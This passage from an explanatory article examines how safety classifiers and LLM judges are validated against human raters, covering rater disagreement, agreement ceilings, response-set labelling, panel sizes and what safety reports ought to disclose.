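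Comparing benchmarks gives weaker evidence on that question. Ferrao and colleagues tested six existing safety classifiers on several datasets, and the classifiers' ranking by F1 score differed greatly between two of the datasets.

| Classifier | WildGuardTest | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.888 | 0.724 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 0.888 | 0.704 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 0.871 | 0.780 |
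| Nemotron Safety 4B | 0.852 | 0.747 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.738 | 0.736 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.512 | 0.814 |

ShieldGemma comes last on the first test and first on the second. WildGuard ties for first on the test its developers built and comes fifth on the other. These rankings are consistent with classifiers doing best on labels that follow the standard they learned. But the two tests also contain different prompts, and many in WildGuardTest disguise a harmful request, so the labels may explain little of the reversal.

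Changing the labels of disputed answers doesn't always change how models rank, as DisaBench showed. A ranking is less likely to change when the models' scores are far apart and the disputed answers are spread evenly among the models.

A cleaner test would replace only the reference labels and keep the texts and the classifiers' verdicts fixed. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes how to interpret such a result for a benchmark on word meanings. If a model had scored well by repeating the old labels, its accuracy should fall on the items whose labels were corrected. Similarly, a safety classifier whose score falls sharply on relabelled answers has probably learned the old raters' standard, including any blind spots. But if the new raters hold different values, the same fall would show only that the classifier doesn't share them.

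## How should safety judges be checked, and how many raters does that take?

Developers usually check a judge model by measuring how often its verdicts match the majority vote of a human panel. They may compare that score with how often a single rater matches the majority. If a randomly chosen rater matches it on 80% of answers and the judge on 85%, the judge appears to be better than a person, but it can reach 85% in very different ways, some of which would be alarming in a safety test.

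### What does 85% mean if people score 80%?

Suppose all raters agree on half of the answers in a test and split 60% to 40% on each of the others. A randomly chosen rater matches the majority label on all of the first half and, on average, 60% of the second half, or 80% overall. The table compares that rater with four hypothetical judges.

| | Matches majority, unanimous answers | Matches majority, contested answers | Matches majority, all answers | Matches a random rater, all answers |
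|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rater | 100% | 60% | 80% | 76% |
| Judge that errs only on contested answers | 100% | 70% | 85% | 77% |
| Judge that errs only on clear answers | 70% | 100% | 85% | 65% |
| Judge that always gives the majority label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Judge that copies the split | 100% | 60% | 80% | 76% |

The judges in the second and third rows both score 85%, but the one in the third row gets 30% of the clear cases wrong, and those could include bomb recipes. The last column shows this difference.

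Scores in that column also can't exceed 80%, because a judge that gives one verdict per answer will disagree with at least 40% of individual raters on every contested answer. A judge could match the majority 100% of the time, so a score of 85% against the majority doesn't exceed any human limit.

A judge that has learned the most common view can score higher on this measure than individual people, who sometimes hold minority views. Its verdicts don't show how many people would object to them. The judge in the last row reproduces the disagreement by answering "unsafe" at random as often as the raters do, and it gets the lowest majority score of the four.

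The rate at which a judge matches the majority is also a measure of raw agreement, which is a poor guide when harm is rare. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers. They criticize the usual check, exact-match agreement, because it ignores chance and so overstates how well judges discriminate.

### How low is the ceiling in real data?

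The year before the work on juries, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how well any classifier could satisfy individual raters. Their main dataset has 1.8 million online comments, each of which 4 to 10 people labeled as toxic or not. They wanted to compare a classifier with each rater's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers. The method has three steps:

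1. Estimate how often raters depart from their primary label. The dataset contains about 100,000 repeat labels, from which the researchers calculate a flip rate e, as in the earlier example of retested raters. They do so separately for comments with different splits, because people are less consistent on contested ones. Where 55% to 60% of raters said "toxic", people contradicted themselves on 29.1% of repeats, so e was 17.6%.
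2. Correct each comment's split. If a share p of raters said "toxic", the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (p − e)/(1 − 2e). A 60% share becomes 65%. Robust DPO makes the same correction, but here the flip rate comes from repeat labels and not from an assumption.
3. Draw new test labels from the corrected shares and score the classifier against them, so that it gets credit only for the raters who would agree with it.

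The researchers applied this to a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority label. It scores perfectly against majority labels, but against primary labels its AUROC was 0.73, its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) was 0.77 and its sensitivity was only 0.49. About half of the "toxic" primary labels are therefore on comments that most raters find acceptable. Majority voting removes those labels from the test, so ignoring them doesn't lower a classifier's score.

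A real classifier's AUROC fell from 0.97 against majority labels to 0.73 against primary labels, which is almost the same as the imaginary classifier's. By this measure, a better classifier of the same kind would satisfy hardly any more people. The method made little difference on a task about word meanings, where the imaginary classifier reached 99.7% accuracy, but the same classifier reached only 62.6% on a task about the credibility of news articles.

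The 0.73 that Gordon and colleagues describe as the best possible score is a ceiling only for classifiers that give a yes/no verdict. A classifier that predicts the share of people who object could reach a higher AUROC, because it could rank a comment that 30% find toxic above one that nobody does. The ceiling also depends on the flip rate, and a second way of estimating that rate, which needs no repeat labels, raised the ceiling to 0.81. The researchers could test the correction on 2,662 cases in which one person had labeled the same comment at least three times. The correction moved the measured accuracy only 27% of the way toward the value based on those people's most frequent labels.

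### When a judge seems to beat the panel

How a judge compares with a rater also depends on whether the rater's own vote counted toward the majority. Suppose a pool of raters splits 60–40 on an answer, and a panel of five from the pool labels it. A panel member matches the panel's majority 70% of the time, but an equally good rater from outside the panel matches it only 54% of the time. A judge that always gives the pool's majority label matches it 68% of the time, so the judge looks slightly worse than a panel member but much better than an outside rater.

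Researchers often favor the judge in another way, by comparing its agreement with the panel's pooled label, such as the median rating, to individual raters' agreement with one another. The pooled label is steadier than any one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave people the same advantage by comparing each rater with the median of the others. They reanalyzed three datasets in which people rated summaries of code, commit messages (a programmer's notes on a change) and the readability of code. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha.

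| Task and judge | Raters with one another | Judge with pooled label | Held-out rater with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, Mistral Large | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| How well a message explains a change, GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The same, contested messages only | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

In the first two rows, the judge beats the raters in the usual comparison but not in the fairer one. The differences from the held-out raters are small or uncertain in all three rows, so the table is stronger evidence against the judge's apparent lead than it is for people being better. On the code summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored significantly below the held-out raters on every criterion.

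Holding out a rater doesn't solve another problem that arises when researchers study contested items separately. If they pick only answers that one rater labeled safe and the other unsafe, the two raters agree 0% of the time by construction. A third safe/unsafe label always matches one of them, so even a coin toss agrees with each rater half of the time on average.

Developers who want to know how a judge performs on contested answers should use one group of raters to find those answers and another to score the judge. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha exceeded the human baseline by 0.43, but that lead isn't enough to show superhuman judgment. He and colleagues then tested a human rater as the judge, using the other two raters' disagreement to identify contested summaries. The human judge led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code. On the same summaries and against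 the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

The arithmetic of pooling and selection also applies to harm labels, but the gaps may differ in size. The raters in this study used five-point scales, on which a judge can stay close to everyone by choosing the middle, and safe/unsafe labels have no middle to choose. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent gain over the older judges in the study, but this may not hold for safety judging, because judging a commit message requires different knowledge from recognizing a dangerous drug interaction.

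He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement:

HCA = Σ w(D_random − D_judge) / Σ w(D_random − D_human), where w = max(0, D_random − D_human)

For each item, D is the average distance from the human ratings, calculated separately for a guesser that picks each rating at its overall frequency, for the judge, and for the raters compared with one another. A score of 0 means the judge is no better than the guesser, and 1 means it is as close to the raters as they are to one another. The weight w falls as raters disagree more, which makes the score steadier but would be a drawback for safety. In a test where 10% of all labels are "unsafe", an answer that one of five raters flags gets a weight of zero. If that rater alone noticed a real danger, the judge can miss it without affecting its score.

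### Letting raters mark every reasonable label

Even a held-out rater may have had to choose between two labels that both seemed reasonable. Most forms accept only one label, so the data doesn't record the other. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) suggest asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. They call the marked labels a response set. For the full answer to the heroin question, a rater who found both "safe" and "unsafe" reasonable would mark both.

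Their statistical model traces the variation in recorded labels to three sources. Raters really differ in which labels they would endorse after careful thought. They also make errors, so the set they report may not be the one they would endorse. Finally, a form that demands one label makes them choose from the set. In matrix form,

observed label shares = F × E × θ

where θ gives the share of raters with each considered response set, E gives the probabilities of reporting one set instead of another by mistake, and F gives the probabilities of choosing each label from a reported set.

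Suppose that 40% of raters consider only "unsafe" reasonable, 30% consider only "safe" reasonable and 30% accept both. If nobody makes an error and everyone who accepts both chooses "safe", the recorded split is 60–40 for "safe". Now suppose a judge matches the raters on which labels are reasonable but outputs "unsafe" when both fit. It will output "unsafe" 70% of the time, so its most frequent label will contradict the panel's majority even though the judge and the raters accept the same labels.

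The recorded labels can't reveal this, because a population in which 40% accept only "unsafe" and 60% accept only "safe" produces the same 60–40 split. Guerdan and colleagues summarize the missing information in one number, β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. If a share p chose "unsafe", the share who consider "unsafe" reasonable is

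p + β(1 − p)

In the example, β is 0.5 and the share is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. With β = 0, it would be 0.4.

### Choosing a judge for toxicity

The researchers tested how much this matters by having five commercial models judge the toxicity of online comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human majority most often, so the usual check would select it. The researchers then used response sets to measure how often each judge would allow or suppress the same comments as people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still the best of the five at β = 0, but at β = 0.3 Mistral Small was the best, and choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead reduced this consistency by 34.5%.

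Raising β from 0 to 0.05 also doubled the measured rate of toxicity when the researchers counted a comment as toxic if at least half of people would accept that label. By the formula above, such a small change affects only comments at or just below an even split, so there must have been many of them.

The result depends on which labels raters would have selected if they had been asked to mark every label they found acceptable. They had made only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values for β. They consider 0.3 plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44, while the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11. But a judge can choose the same labels as people and still differ from them in which other labels it would accept. The model also assumes that all raters with the same response set choose from it in the same way, though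 a cautious person who is torn may choose "unsafe" more often than a lenient one.

The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine models. The largest loss from choosing a judge by forced-choice labels is now 31%. Both percentages are worst cases. On some tasks the usual check identified the best judge, but on others it failed badly even with β = 0 for the human raters. In one comparison of summary fluency, a forced-choice score ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

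Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do when two labels fit, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, developers can collect response sets, or collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small part of the data. In their experiments, choosing judges with 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as choosing them with complete response sets. For data that contains only forced choices, they advise comparing the judge's distribution of labels with the raters' distribution instead of comparing majority labels.

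Adding a "maybe" option is different from making the definition of harm stricter. In *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), an article from a Stanford University AI institute, Mitchell Gordon warns that precise definitions may lead people to suppress their real views and give the "right" answer. That is acceptable if the developer is checking whether a judge follows a written policy, but estimating how many people would object to an answer requires raters' real views.

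### More answers or more raters?

The number of raters a developer needs depends on what the labels are for. Finding the majority view on a single contested answer takes a large panel. If the rater pool splits 60–40, a panel of five often sides with the minority, while a panel of 25 finds the majority view 85% of the time and a panel of 101 finds it 98% of the time.

To estimate an average unsafe rate, it is better to spread the ratings over many answers and many people. When the same K people each label the same N answers, the variance of the measured rate is

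V_answers/N + V_raters/K + V_rest/(N × K)

The middle term reflects differences in strictness, and more answers don't reduce it. The next table uses estimates from Homan and colleagues' multilevel model of DICES, in which raters differed nearly as much as conversations did. For an unsafe rate of 30%, the three variances are roughly 0.041, 0.035 and 0.134. Every row has 5,000 ratings.

| Raters × answers | Approximate 95% margin | Margin if every rating came from a different person |
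|---|---|---|
| 5 × 1,000 | ±17 points | ±2 points |
| 40 × 125 | ±7 points | ±4 points |
| 100 × 50 | ±7 points | ±6 points |

If five people do all the labeling and an analyst treats their 5,000 labels as independent, the reported margin of error will be about one-tenth of the true one. The understatement is smaller when the same raters compare two models, because a strict rater is strict with both.

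Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied such comparisons by resampling the labels in DICES-350. They simulated two models that label each conversation as a panel would. They drew both models' labels from the same pool as the human reference, then randomly altered 30% of the second model's labels. A reliable test should find that the first model is better.

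They resampled raters in two ways. One drew labels separately for each conversation, as if each person had labeled only one. The other drew whole people, with all of their labels. The first test used 5,000 ratings to compare the models' accuracy, measured against the human majority. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally accurate, was 0.019 when drawing labels separately and 0.045 when drawing whole people. Both are below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but drawing whole people removes most of the margin.

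Measures that compare the full spread of labels needed only 1,000 ratings. With 100 raters on each of 10 conversations, the average difference between the models' label shares and the raters' gave a p-value of 0.032. These measures are more sensitive than comparisons of majority labels because scattered changes shift the split but rarely reverse the majority. For example, if 90% of a panel says "safe" and coin tosses replace 30% of the labels, the "safe" share falls by 12 points to about 78%, which leaves the majority label unchanged.

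Altering 30% of the labels creates a large difference between the models. When Pandita and colleagues altered 20%, the results for accuracy against the majority were not significant even with 50,000 ratings. The results for the difference in label shares were significant with 2,500 ratings, again with 100 raters per conversation. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the panel size that gave the lowest p-value.

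Ten conversations would still be far too few for most safety tests. The simulation spread its errors evenly, so every conversation contained some evidence of them. A real judge, however, might fail only on one rare kind of harm. If that kind makes up 2% of answers, a random sample of 10 answers will miss it 82% of the time, however many people label each one.

The best panel size also depends on the data available. In a dataset of toxic comments with five ratings each, tests based on the majority label often did best with one rating per comment. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, the results looked similar. Resampling five people's ratings can't show what 100 people would add. A developer could therefore use a broad sample with a few ratings per answer from many different people, and a smaller one with 40 to 100 raters per answer to check whether the judge predicts their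 disagreement.

### What should a safety report disclose?

To judge the labels behind a published unsafe rate, a reader needs to know:

- **What raters could answer.** The report should give the exact question and options, including any "unsure" or "both are reasonable". In the toxicity experiment, the choice of the best judge depended on labels that raters might have accepted but couldn't record.
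- **How many people did the labeling.** A total of 5,000 ratings could mean a margin of ±2 points or ±17. The margin should come from a method that treats raters as people.
- **How a held-out rater scores on the same answers.** Without that baseline, Mistral Large appeared to judge the readability of code better than people did.
- **How the judge does on clear and contested answers separately.** An overall score of 85% can hide a judge that fails on 30% of the clear cases. Different raters should select the contested answers and score the judge on them.
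- **Agreement corrected for chance, along with sensitivity and specificity.** Raw agreement flatters a judge when harm is rare, and the Rogan–Gladen correction needs the other two figures.
- **How often raters and the judge contradict themselves.** Repeat labels made it possible to separate slips from settled opinions about toxicity. Judges need the same check, since Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that their scores varied between runs, in the worst case almost arbitrarily.
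- **The threshold for "unsafe", and the rate at other thresholds.** If many answers are close to an even split, a small change can double the rate.
- **How the judge treats refusals.** A judge that favors compliance on contested requests will penalize a cautious model even if its overall agreement with raters is high.

Readers could calculate several of these figures themselves if developers released the individual ratings with a code for each rater. Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often omit these codes, so readers can't tell whether 5,000 labels came from five people or 5,000. The codes carry the same privacy risk as models of individual raters, so developers would need the raters' consent and should leave out personal details the analysis doesn't need.
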